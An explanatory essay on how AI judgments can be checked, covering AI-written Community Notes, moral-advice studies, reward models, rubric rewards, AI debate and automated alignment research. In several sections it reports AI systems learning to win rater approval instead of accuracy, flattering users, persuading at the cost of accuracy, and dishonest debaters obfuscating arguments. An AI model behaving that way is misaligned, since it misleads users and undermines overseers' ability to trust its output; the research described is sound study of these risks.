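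Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Politically moderate raters scored the AI notes about 10 percentage points higher. The advantage was smaller among people with more extreme views, particularly on the right. Fewer AI notes were published (13% against 18%), but this comparison is biased against AI notes because X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had slightly higher scores.

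In the reasons they gave, raters more often credited the AI notes with good sources and less often called them biased. But raters who found fault with a note marked it "incorrect" about equally often for AI notes (24%) and human notes (23%), a difference that could easily be chance. So the AI's advantage seems to have come from sourcing and tone, with no sign that raters found its notes more accurate. Critical raters also called AI notes unnecessary more often (37%, against 26% for human notes). In many of those cases, the AI had corrected a joke, satire or an opinion.

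People still decide which notes appear, but they see only what the AI submits. Miller and colleagues' AI writer learned from notes that people had rated helpful. It discards drafts it predicts will fail, and it may delete a note after as few as three ratings if the note then looks unlikely to be published. This saves volunteers a lot of time, but it rewards the AI for winning approval, which matches accuracy only when raters can recognise an accurate note. An accurate note that one side is sure to dislike may never reach the raters.

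### What can be looked up, and when

Suppose a post says that recorded crime in a city doubled last year and adds a joke about the mayor's foreign accent. Anyone can check the statistic against the police figures. Moderators can often also check whether a quotation is genuine or where a video was filmed. No record will show whether the joke demeans immigrants. And if the statistic is right but the post compares last year with a year of unusually little crime, people who agree on every number may still disagree about whether the post is misleading.

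The two kinds of question are hard to separate even in surveys. Wojcik and colleagues asked people separately whether a post was accurate and whether they agreed with its main claim. Notes made people less likely to agree with the claim but had no clear effect on how accurate they thought the post was. The researchers suspect that many people accepted the correction and still felt that the post expressed "a larger truth".

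A moderator may also have to decide before a question of fact is settled. In February 2021, Facebook began removing claims that COVID-19 was man-made. In May it stopped, citing ongoing investigations into the origin of the virus. Facebook no longer considered it safe to treat the claim as false, but the reversal didn't show that the claim was true. A classifier trained on labels from March would have kept removing such posts, and it would have scored well against other labels from March.

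As with bail, whether to act before the evidence is available depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Removing a claim can also delay the discovery of a mistake, because it makes the evidence harder to share.

Adding a note is milder, since readers can still see the post and judge for themselves, but notes can go out of date too. X also uses AI to draft notes, which volunteers then rate and help revise. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) reports that the status of such a note locks after two weeks without changes. By comparison, Facebook took more than three months to change its position on the origin of COVID-19.

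### Averaging disagreement out or keeping it

Developers who take a majority vote treat raters as unreliable instruments whose errors cancel out. This works well for factual questions. If nine people independently judge whether a quotation is genuine, and each is right 80% of the time, the majority will be right 98% of the time. More raters don't help with the joke about immigrants. A thousand raters would show more precisely that 60% of people find it toxic, but they wouldn't show that the other 40% are mistaken.

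When the standard is contested, there is good reason to keep the individual ratings. With only the majority label, a platform can't tell a comment that mildly annoys a few people everywhere from one that nearly everyone in a small minority finds degrading, and it may want to treat the two differently.

A platform that keeps the ratings still has to decide how much weight to give each one. Some ratings are slips, as the people who contradicted themselves show. Others are sincere but arguably deserve little weight, such as a racist's opinion that an anti-Black post is harmless. Discounting that opinion is a moral judgment, and the platform should admit that instead of calling the rater careless.

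Personal filters avoid part of the problem by letting each reader decide what to hide. They work well for swearing, which mainly harms readers who dislike it. They do much less for a student whose classmates are sharing a post that mocks her, because hiding it from her doesn't stop everyone else from seeing it. The platform still has to make one decision about the post for everyone.

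## Moral advice, where it is disputed whether any fact could settle the answer

People ask chatbots whether to tell a friend that her boyfriend is cheating and whether to speak up when someone makes an off-colour joke (both examples are from Scientific American's *Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT*). They also ask what they owe their parents and whether a tax is just. A survey may be the best available standard for whether a joke offends people, but it can't establish what anyone ought to do, because most people could be mistaken. Philosophers disagree about what it would mean for them to be mistaken.

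Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she must give up her job in another city to look after her father, who has early dementia. Much of a good answer is factual, such as how long he can safely live alone, what paid care would cost, and whether he would want her to come. A mistake about any of these could easily lead her to the wrong decision, and a doctor, a care agency or the father himself could correct it. But two of her friends might agree on every fact and still disagree about whether a grown child owes a parent this much. Similarly, economists can estimate how much an inheritance tax raises without learning whether parents are entitled to leave everything to their children.

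Some statements combine a factual claim with a moral judgment. If the woman's brother says she is "neglecting" their father, he is making one claim about how often she visits and another about how often she should.

In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, Cox (2026) calls uncertainty about what one ought to do "normative uncertainty". A self-driving car might calculate almost exactly how badly each possible crash would hurt each person, and its designers could still be unsure whether it should hit one person to spare five. Cox suggests thinking of this as the part of our uncertainty "that the machine cannot resolve". Whether a machine could resolve it depends on what makes a moral answer correct.

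### Three accounts of a correct answer

Moral realists believe that there is a fact about what the woman owes her father, and that it doesn't depend on what she or her society thinks. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, about 62% accepted or leaned towards realism and about 26% towards anti-realism.

Moral realists disagree about what kind of fact would settle a moral question. Richard Boyd identifies goodness with a cluster of things that meet human needs, such as friendship and control over one's own life. An overseer who accepted this could compare how parents and children fared in families that chose differently. But someone who thinks the woman must keep a promise to her father, no matter how everyone fares, would say the comparison measured the wrong thing. Derek Parfit thought moral truths were more like mathematical ones, which people learn by thinking. The usual method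 is reflective equilibrium, in which people compare general principles with their convictions about particular cases and revise whichever seems less plausible. An overseer could examine a chatbot's answers this way, but moral philosophers have no agreed axioms from which to prove an opponent wrong.

Constructivists think that a correct answer is whatever the right procedure or point of view would produce. According to T. M. Scanlon, an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. An overseer could ask the father and daughter for their objections to each principle, but would then have to decide whose objections were reasonable, which is a moral judgment. According to Sharon Street, what the daughter has reason to do depends on what follows from her own values once she has the facts right. Street's view comes closest to allowing a test, because a researcher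 could ask the daughter in five years whether she chose well. But five years of caring for her father might change the values she judges by, just as illness can change what a patient wants.

Expressivists, such as Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard, think moral claims express attitudes or plans instead of describing facts. On this view, someone who says the woman ought to go home is endorsing her going. Blackburn argues that people can still call moral claims true and admit that they might be mistaken, meaning roughly that they would change their minds if they improved their outlook. An overseer could check whether a chatbot's answer changes when someone corrects its facts or describes the father's situation more vividly. But deciding whether the change is an improvement takes another moral judgment.

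None of these positions seems to offer a test that an overseer could run without making a moral judgment. On all of them, though, an answer is suspect if it relies on a false belief about dementia, or if it imposes duties on daughters but not on sons for no reason. A ruthless egoist with accurate beliefs could pass all such checks, so passing them doesn't show that the advice is good, just as consistency doesn't show that a forecast is accurate.

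### Does history supply the answer later?

In 1688, four men in Germantown, Pennsylvania, signed a protest against slavery, and the Quaker authorities declined to act on it. Almost everyone now agrees with the four men. If an AI adviser had sided with them at the time, it is disputed whether today's agreement would prove its advice right, and any such proof would have come far too late to be useful.

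Part of the dispute over slavery was factual. Its defenders claimed that enslaved people were content and couldn't run their own lives, and people who escaped showed that this was false. The judgment that slavery was wrong is harder to treat as a discovery. Geologists accepted that continents move largely because of magnetic patterns in the sea floor, which they wouldn't have found if the continents had stayed still. It is hard to say what anyone would have observed differently if slavery had been permissible.

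A weaker standard is whether people changed their minds for good reasons. Many British readers learned what slavery was like from the 1789 autobiography of Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved, and learning this was a good reason to turn against slavery. But slavery in the United States ended through a war, and the Confederacy could have won that war without having the better argument.

Moral opinion can also reverse. In 1907, Indiana passed a law allowing the compulsory sterilisation of people the state considered unfit, and the US Supreme Court upheld a similar Virginia law in 1927. Someone grading the moral opinions of 1900 in 1927 might well have marked opponents of eugenics wrong, whereas a grader today would mark them right. But today's grader would be using today's values, which people in 2126 may not share.

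A realist can say that slavery was always wrong and that people discovered this, but later agreement is evidence only if later people were better placed to judge. Scanlon's followers can say that enslaved people could always reasonably reject any principle that allowed slavery, and that others took too long to listen. On Street's view, a slaveholder with coherent values and accurate beliefs might have made no mistake by his own standards. An expressivist who calls abolition progress is expressing approval of it, and can add that slavery was wrong even when most people accepted it. So under all four views, the passage of time alone does not verify a moral judgment.

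Later opinion would be an even worse check on AI advice if people had formed it by listening to AI. Prewitt (2024), in *Will AI Improve Exponentially At Value Judgments?*, describes how people may defer more to AI systems as the systems get better at predicting their moral answers, so that human opinion drifts towards the predictions. The systems would then appear to improve at moral judgment even if they hadn't changed. A coma forecast can confirm itself in a similar way, when it leads doctors to withdraw treatment.

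### Being rated wise

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 286 American adults compared ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act was or wasn't wrong. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair, and the other was one of the best by 68 philosophy undergraduates. The participants didn't know that a computer had written any of them. They tended to find GPT-4's passages more intelligent, fair and trustworthy, and to agree with them more, but saw no significant difference in compassion. On a scale from −10 (always preferring GPT-4) to +10 (always preferring the student), the median for intelligence was −3, which a participant would get by choosing GPT-4 six times, the student three times and neither once.

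Once Aharoni and colleagues revealed that a computer had written half of the passages, 80% of participants identified the source correctly more than half the time.

The acts included robbing someone at gunpoint and wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Most people already know armed robbery is wrong, so the ratings probably reflect how well each writer explained a familiar verdict. GPT-4's passages were also about a quarter longer.

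A 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues used harder questions and compared GPT-4o with a more distinguished adviser, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times column The Ethicist. Nine hundred participants rated advice on 50 dilemmas, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance. Some of the columns may have been in GPT-4o's training data.

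Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) avoided that problem in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* by using 20 dilemmas that appeared after GPT-4's release. They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so it could imitate his style. When participants had to choose without knowing the source, they preferred GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. A small panel of academics and clergy preferred it 55.5% of the time, but that difference from 50% could easily be chance.

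In a second study with 642 people, 72.6% of those who had seen only the dilemma wanted advice from a human. Among those who read both pieces of advice with the sources labelled, 53.2% preferred Appiah's, compared with 46.3% of those who read them without labels. Both groups read the same advice, so the seven-point difference reflects what people thought of the source.

These studies are good evidence that many people find AI advice useful, but not that the advice is correct, because the researchers had no correct answers to compare it with. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus similarly doubts that quick ratings from online workers are more reliable than an answer Appiah thought about at length. Terwiesch told the magazine that a persuasive adviser can also persuade people that its ethical advice is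 good.

Using experts as judges doesn't remove the problem, and Prewitt thinks it only begs the question in a different way. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. The program couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so it could only approximate the one who trained it. Someone would have to show that she was a moral expert before treating her verdicts as the correct answers.

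### Grading the reasoning

Some researchers grade how an AI system reasons about a dilemma without deciding which verdict is correct. For *MoReBench* (Chiu and colleagues, 2025), 53 people with a background in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for each of 1,000 scenarios. A criterion might require an answer to consider a particular person's interests. The writers weighted each criterion from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important), and a language model judges whether an answer meets it. On average, the reasoning of 14 models from 2025 met 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48% of those about weighing considerations logically.

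Chiu and colleagues had experts write strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the cases, to check that the criteria didn't favour one side. The two sets of arguments averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference well within chance. Similar scores are appropriate if both conclusions are defensible, but they also mean that two chatbots could give the woman opposite advice about her father and both get high marks.

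The method assumes that experts can tell which questions have more than one defensible answer and which considerations a good answer must mention. More than 80% of these experts came from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. Experts from elsewhere might have insisted on different considerations, perhaps about a daughter's duties.

Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that the low scores reflect the test more than the models. They asked models to write criteria for a scenario, as the experts had, and measured how much of the experts' content the models' criteria covered.

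| Model | Share of experts' content in the model's own criteria | Score for an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The models can evidently list most of the considerations the experts had in mind. But LLaMA 3.2 3B, a very small model, did almost as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests that the task is easy. Zhu and Lazar accept that listing considerations is a different skill from organising them into a sound argument.

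They also found, more troublingly for the benchmark, that 44% of the experts' rubrics broke its rule about how general a criterion should be. Rewriting those rubrics to follow the rule raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points, although the answers stayed the same.

In a 2026 *Nature* roadmap, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, including researchers at Google DeepMind, called for tests of moral competence, which they define as giving appropriate answers because of the considerations that matter morally. They distinguish this from moral performance, which is just giving appropriate answers. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) explains what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, which is that nothing in a language model's design guarantees that the process behind an answer resembles the moral reasoning it appears to show.

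The philosopher Joshua May, a co-author of the roadmap, described some of the proposed tests to UAB Reporter (2026). Researchers would write unusual cases that models couldn't have seen in training, then vary the wording and details. A model's answers should reflect that lying to one's spouse may be acceptable when planning a surprise party, but that the day of the week makes no difference. May doesn't think current systems are morally competent, but he thinks future ones might be.

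Such tests can reveal faults even when no one knows the right verdict. Zhu and Lazar cite a study in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) likewise checks whether a model keeps identifying the same moral features when a scenario changes in ways that shouldn't matter. In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Kilov, Hendy and colleagues warn that most tests are too easy because their scenarios already highlight the moral features. In an actual message to a chatbot, the woman might mention a promise to her father only after three paragraphs about her landlord.

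But the testers have to know which changes shouldn't matter. The day of the week clearly shouldn't. People disagree, though, about whether it matters that a starving child lives in another country, so a tester who treats distance as irrelevant has taken a side. Haas and colleagues recognise that moral norms vary between cultures, and suggest that culturally specific tests may be necessary. Such tests could show whether a model understands a society's norms, but a realist would still want to know whether those norms are right.

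### What developers tell their models

Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and their co-authors write that by good values they "don't mean a fixed set of 'correct' values", but genuine care and the practical wisdom to apply it. According to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Anthropic is more interested in Claude's ethical practice than in its ethical theorising. It hopes that Claude, like a decent person, can act well without first settling the philosophical questions, in a way that people from many ethical traditions would recognise as sensible.

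The constitution also absolutely prohibits a few things, such as giving serious help with a biological attack. It asks Claude to put human oversight above its own ethical judgment for now, because training may have given it bad values without anyone noticing. That precaution is reasonable for a company that can't verify its model's moral judgment.

OpenAI puts more emphasis on following instructions. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026), it writes that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". It wants models to follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, partly out of respect for human autonomy. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) rules out helping with grave harms such as genocide and terrorism. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI says that AI should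 let people explore and debate even controversial topics without arbitrary restrictions.

Both companies still make moral choices on their users' behalf. Lawfare describes the values in Anthropic's constitution as those of Western, educated, rich democracies, centred on the autonomous individual, though Anthropic also uses the constitution to ask Claude to be reticent on contested political questions. *Governing AI through character* argues that a company exercises power when it reduces many moral outlooks to a short list of principles, because the list determines which disagreements the model can still express. OpenAI's emphasis on autonomy is also a moral position, and someone who thinks family duty comes before personal choice might not share it.

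### Stating a view, setting out the positions, or deferring

The simplest reason for a chatbot to state a view is that the woman asked for one. A list of considerations can mislead her if it gives weak and strong ones equal space, and she can argue more easily with a stated opinion than with an unstated one that shapes the list. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues that the best models probably reason better about morality than the median person, though its main evidence is that readers can try the models themselves. If the article is right, withholding the models' views deprives people of something useful.

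A chatbot could also give its confidence in each view. Suppose it assigns a 60% probability to the view that the woman may stay where she is and 40% to the view that staying would wrong her father. Cox argues against simply picking one view, because that ignores the stakes. If wronging him is ten units bad and a needless sacrifice is three, staying has an expected badness of 0.4 × 10 = 4 and going home has one of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, so she should go home. The arithmetic is the same for a bail decision, but a court can check whether 30% of defendants rated a 30% risk commit crimes. Nobody has a set of dilemmas with known answers for checking whether the 40% is calibrated.

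A chatbot that states moral views would also give similar opinions to a very large number of people. If it is wrong about what children owe their parents, it will give many families the same wrong advice, whereas the mistakes of individual friends and priests may partly cancel out.

Setting out the main positions reduces that danger and suits questions on which informed people disagree, such as whether an inheritance tax is just. But the chatbot has to describe the disagreement fairly. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared language models' judgments of real dilemmas with people's. The models matched people where most people agreed, but where people were divided, the models failed to capture the range of opinion and relied on a narrower set of values. Prompting them to consider more values substantially reduced the gap. A balanced answer can also be evasive. Chiu and colleagues found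 that two Claude models from 2025 often recommended a "nuanced compromise" in their reasoning instead of concrete steps.

In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka argues that some decisions should be left to people even if an AI system would decide correctly. Someone facing life in prison deserves a decision from a person who appreciates what that sentence means for a human life, and a judge who hands the decision to software denies them this respect. The argument is strongest for judges and doctors, who have power over others. It applies less to the woman, who would still make the decision herself after hearing an opinion. Prewitt goes further, arguing that people should use AI to understand an ethical decision but refuse its influence on the part that no evidence can settle. That would protect the independence of human opinion, but it would be odd for her to let a neighbour influence her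 and not a chatbot whose answer included something the neighbour had missed.

The chatbot's best response to the woman is probably to get the facts right, set out the considerations that divide thoughtful people and, if she wants an opinion, give one along with the premise it depends on. She can then reject the opinion by rejecting the premise, for example that parents who made sacrifices are owed the same in return. She can also test the chatbot by having her brother describe the same situation from his side. If it tells her that she needn't go home but tells him that she must, neither of them should rely on it.

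## Training AI on tasks whose answers cannot be checked

Moral advice has no answer key, which is a problem for developers when they train a chatbot. Training rewards some of a model's answers over others, so something has to score them. Software can score code or a maths problem, but the score for an essay, a business strategy or a judgment about which research idea is promising is somebody's opinion. Training then pushes the model towards the answers that person prefers.

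### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a developer gives the model tasks that software can check, such as writing a program that passes certain tests or a proof in a formal language. The model makes several attempts at each task, the software scores each success 1 and each failure 0, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Suppose two of eight attempts pass. A common version of the method subtracts the average score, 0.25, from each attempt's score, so each success counts +0.75 and each failure −0.25. The developer can repeat this millions of times without anyone reading the answers.

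The software can still reward the wrong thing. A program can pass its tests by storing the expected outputs, and a valid proof may prove a slightly different statement than the mathematician meant. But a developer who notices the problem can usually write a better test.

Nobody can write such a test for an essay. Developers commonly show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better, then train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score r such that

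P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

An answer that scores one point higher than another should win about 73% of comparisons between them. The developer then trains the main model to earn high scores. Some developers replace the human raters with another AI model. This is cheaper, but the score is still a matter of opinion.

Rater approval is a proxy for quality, and where the two differ, training favours approval. Suppose that busy raters approve of 70% of plain, correct answers and 75% of confident, well-organised wrong ones. A model that can produce both kinds would receive more reward, on average, for the wrong ones.

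### How uneven the results are

AI agents, models that use tools and work through long tasks on their own, are now very good at research tasks with a numerical score. For example, they have beaten human experts at speeding up the training of a small language model. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between such tasks and open-ended ones.

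The main evidence in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) comes from an experiment with two unpublished machine-learning papers. The team gave an agent each paper's research question, six days, $3,000 of access to Claude Opus 4.8 and extra computing power for experiments. Researchers who had worked on the original papers then graded the agent's papers as if for a leading conference, on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). One paper scored 2 and the other scored 1.

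The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a survey question beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents also started with hypotheses much like the human researchers', but they abandoned their best ideas after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

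The agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, and their own reviewing software never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the research. The AI reviews contained many of the human experts' criticisms, but listed the fatal ones among many minor ones.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may therefore be better at judging research than at producing it. If so, developers could use AI reviewers to supply the missing reward. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its recommendations too much weight. A model trained on that tool's scores would have received rewards for poor papers.

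Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written what they were reading, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, acknowledge that people know them for a particular position on how fast AI will progress, which could have influenced the study. But a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in similar ways, and neither rejection was close.

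Anonymous peer review would remove some of the bias but add a lot of noise. When the conference NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun.

Other results also suggest that the agents can do open-ended research, but not reliably. In *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent once surpassed the solution in a paper that a leading conference had singled out for distinction, but it couldn't do so consistently. The evaluation organisation METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff considered none of the designs useful, yet the newest models had risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within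 a year. Both statements can be true only if the bar is lower than usefulness or if they refer to different models. Either way, performance is improving, and the full title of METR's own report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

The evidence doesn't isolate the effect of training rewards, so they may not explain the whole gap. Open-ended research is hard for people too, and its graders are less consistent than a test suite. Some of the agents' failures didn't involve uncheckable judgment. For example, both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which a simple program could have detected.

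### Learning to win approval

In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested what happens when models are rewarded for human approval on tasks that have correct answers. They used a standard form of human feedback to train small language models to answer questions about long stories and write programs. People then had three to ten minutes to judge whether each answer was right. Training made the models more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the story questions and 18 on the programs. Some of the faulty programs passed every test the judges tried.

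Nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone. The result is more a warning about the method than a measurement of today's models, which are far more capable and have more varied training. The time limits also matter, because a person with a whole day could have caught many of the errors.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believed had weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check.

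Later that year, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published a much larger study of persuasion in *Science*. Nearly 77,000 people in the UK discussed political issues with 19 language models. Additional training increased the models' persuasiveness by as much as 51%. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The researchers were trying to make the models persuasive, so the study doesn't show how often ordinary training makes models more persuasive but less accurate.

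All of this research depended on someone being able to check the claims or answers. Wen's method requires a list of correct answers, so it couldn't show whether training had the same effect on a chatbot's moral advice.

### Paying for written criteria

A developer can make the reward less vague by giving graders a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot what to do about a two-month-old baby with a temperature of 38.5°C. An invented rubric might look like this:

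| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get urgent medical care | +10 |
| Describes danger signs, such as difficulty breathing | +5 |
| Uses plain language | +3 |
| Explains how to take the temperature correctly | +2 |
| Recommends ibuprofen, which is unsuitable at this age | −8 |

An answer can earn at most 20 points. Answer A recommends urgent care in plain language but meets no other criteria, so it gets 13 points, or 65%. Answer B meets the other three positive criteria but doesn't recommend urgent care, so it gets 10 points, or 50%. An answer that met every positive criterion but also recommended ibuprofen would get 12 points, or 60%. In training, another AI model scores each answer, and the percentage is used as the reward.

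If the rubric's author had given urgent care only 5 points, the maximum would fall to 15, A would get 53% and B would get 67%, so training would favour B. Most doctors would call that a bad rubric, and they could cite evidence about how often a fever in so young a baby is serious. But the number of points clear language deserves compared with a fuller list of danger signs depends partly on what people should value in an answer.

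OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, uses this format to test models on 5,000 health conversations. A group of 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries wrote its 48,562 criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points. When the benchmark was released, the best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 60%, and GPT-4o scored 32%. An AI grader applies the criteria, and OpenAI found that it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

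Those scores measure how fully an answer does what physicians think it should. They are valuable because physicians know a great deal about what helps patients, but they aren't based on whether any patient recovered. The physicians chose the criteria and weights within a framework that OpenAI designed, and patients might have weighted the criteria differently. The rewritten rubrics in the moral reasoning tests showed that the choice of criteria can matter a great deal.

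Rubrics seem to work as rewards. In the 2025 study *Rubrics as Rewards*, Anisha Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model on medical questions with rubric-based rewards. On part of HealthBench, it scored up to about 30% higher, in relative terms, than a model rewarded with a single overall rating. The test also graded answers against rubrics, so some of the gain may come from learning to satisfy lists of criteria.

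A model can satisfy such a list without giving better advice. It might include danger signs in every answer, even one about a stubbed toe, because rubrics so often reward them. It could also recommend a dangerous dose of paracetamol for the baby without losing points, because the rubric above has no criterion about paracetamol. The rubric's author can add one later, but only if someone who knows the correct dose notices the mistake.

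### Letting AI systems argue

Sometimes an answer is too complicated for the available judge to assess. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person decides which one won. Training would reward the winner. The proposal relies on the idea that refuting a lie is easier than defending one.

One AI system might claim that a company can cancel a 1,000-page contract at any time. A judge with ten minutes can't read the whole contract to check. But if a second system points to a clause on page 612 that forbids cancellation for five years, the judge needs to read only that clause. The first system may then point to an exception on page 840, which the judge reads too. The judge follows only one line of argument, and each system has an incentive to direct the judge to the weakest part of the other's case.

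Irving and colleagues stated the idea mathematically. A judge who can check only short proofs can settle the problems in the class NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and is probably much larger. PSPACE includes problems about who wins a game when both sides play perfectly. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no mistakes, so experiments are needed to find out what happens with real debaters and judges.

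The early results were mixed. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short exchanges of arguments didn't help people answer hard questions about stories they had too little time to read. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues had skilled human debaters argue over similar questions. Judges who couldn't see the whole story were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time when a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

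Akbir Khan and colleagues then used AI debaters in 2024. Each question had two possible answers. The debaters could read the story and the judges couldn't, though software checked whether the debaters' quotes were genuine.

| Judge | Accuracy without help | Accuracy after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| A weaker AI model | 48% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 88% |

Selecting debaters for persuasiveness made the judges more accurate. Wen's models also learned to be persuasive, about stories from the same collection of questions, but their judges became easier to fool. The experiments differ in many ways, but one plausible reason for the different results is that debaters face an opponent who can expose a false claim.

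Another 2024 study, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, used weaker AI models as judges and covered more kinds of question, including maths and coding. Debate beat a single adviser on every kind. It also clearly beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed when everyone had the same information. The judge in the contract example lacks time to read, but someone who has read every page and still can't follow the reasoning may get much less help from a debate.

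A dishonest debater can also produce an argument so intricate that nobody can locate the mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) illustrates this with prime numbers. Suppose an AI system falsely claims that a 600-digit number is prime. It divides the possible factors into 100 ranges and asserts that none of the ranges contains a factor. One assertion is false, but finding out which would take far too much computation for either side. The opponent may know from a quick test that the number isn't prime, because such tests don't have to find a factor. If it has to pick one assertion to challenge, it will probably pick a true one and lose. (A judge could run the quick test as well, but the example stands for disputes in which nobody has such a test to show the judge.)

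In prover-estimator debate, one system, the prover, divides its claim into parts. Its opponent, the estimator, doesn't have to find the false step and only gives each part a probability of being true. The prover then picks a part and argues that its probability is too high or too low. Here the estimator can assign 99% to all 100 ranges, which fits its estimate that exactly one assertion is false. The prover can't locate the factor either, so it can't pick a range for which 99% is clearly wrong.

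The paper proves that an honest debater can win this way with about as much computation as its opponent, under certain stability assumptions. These require, roughly, that the correct answer have an argument that survives small errors in the estimator's probabilities. A chain of 100 independent steps that must all be true doesn't qualify, because even if each step is 99% likely to be true, the whole chain has only a 37% chance of holding. Many legal and philosophical arguments probably have a similar weakness, since one doubtful premise can ruin them.

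In the experiments, the researchers hid the correct answers from the judges but had to know them to calculate the 76% and 88% figures. The results give some reason to expect debate to help with a question that has an answer nobody knows yet, such as whether a disputed theorem is true, but much less support for using it on a question that may have no answer.

Suppose two systems debate whether the woman from the previous section must move home to care for her father. One might catch the other exaggerating the cost of care, and the judge would then understand the decision better. But on how much she owes him, the system whose premise the judge already finds attractive will win. Over many debates, training would teach both systems what judges tend to believe, much as a reward model does.

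Researchers could still test whether judges with different moral views reach the same verdict after the same debate. If the verdicts depended mainly on the judges' initial views, that would be good evidence that debate wasn't revealing an answer.

### Research on AI alignment

Research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably behave as people intend, includes some tasks whose answers can be checked and some whose answers cannot. Developers want AI agents to do more of this research, so how well the agents can be trained and checked affects how safe later systems will be.

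Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is most optimistic about automating work that people can evaluate with experiments or formal methods. For example, researchers can change how they train a model and measure whether it deceives people less often in a test. He calls the rest conceptual alignment research, which includes questions such as whether good behaviour in today's tests is evidence about a much more capable system that may recognise when it is being tested. Experiments can inform the answer, but someone has to argue that today's model is similar enough to the future one.

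AI agents are already doing well at the measurable part of alignment research. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that its automated researchers, working to improve scores, had found ways to reduce alignment failures, including deception, while preserving the models' other abilities. For deception, the best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. It also worked on a model 4.5 times as large and in a separate test with longer conversations.

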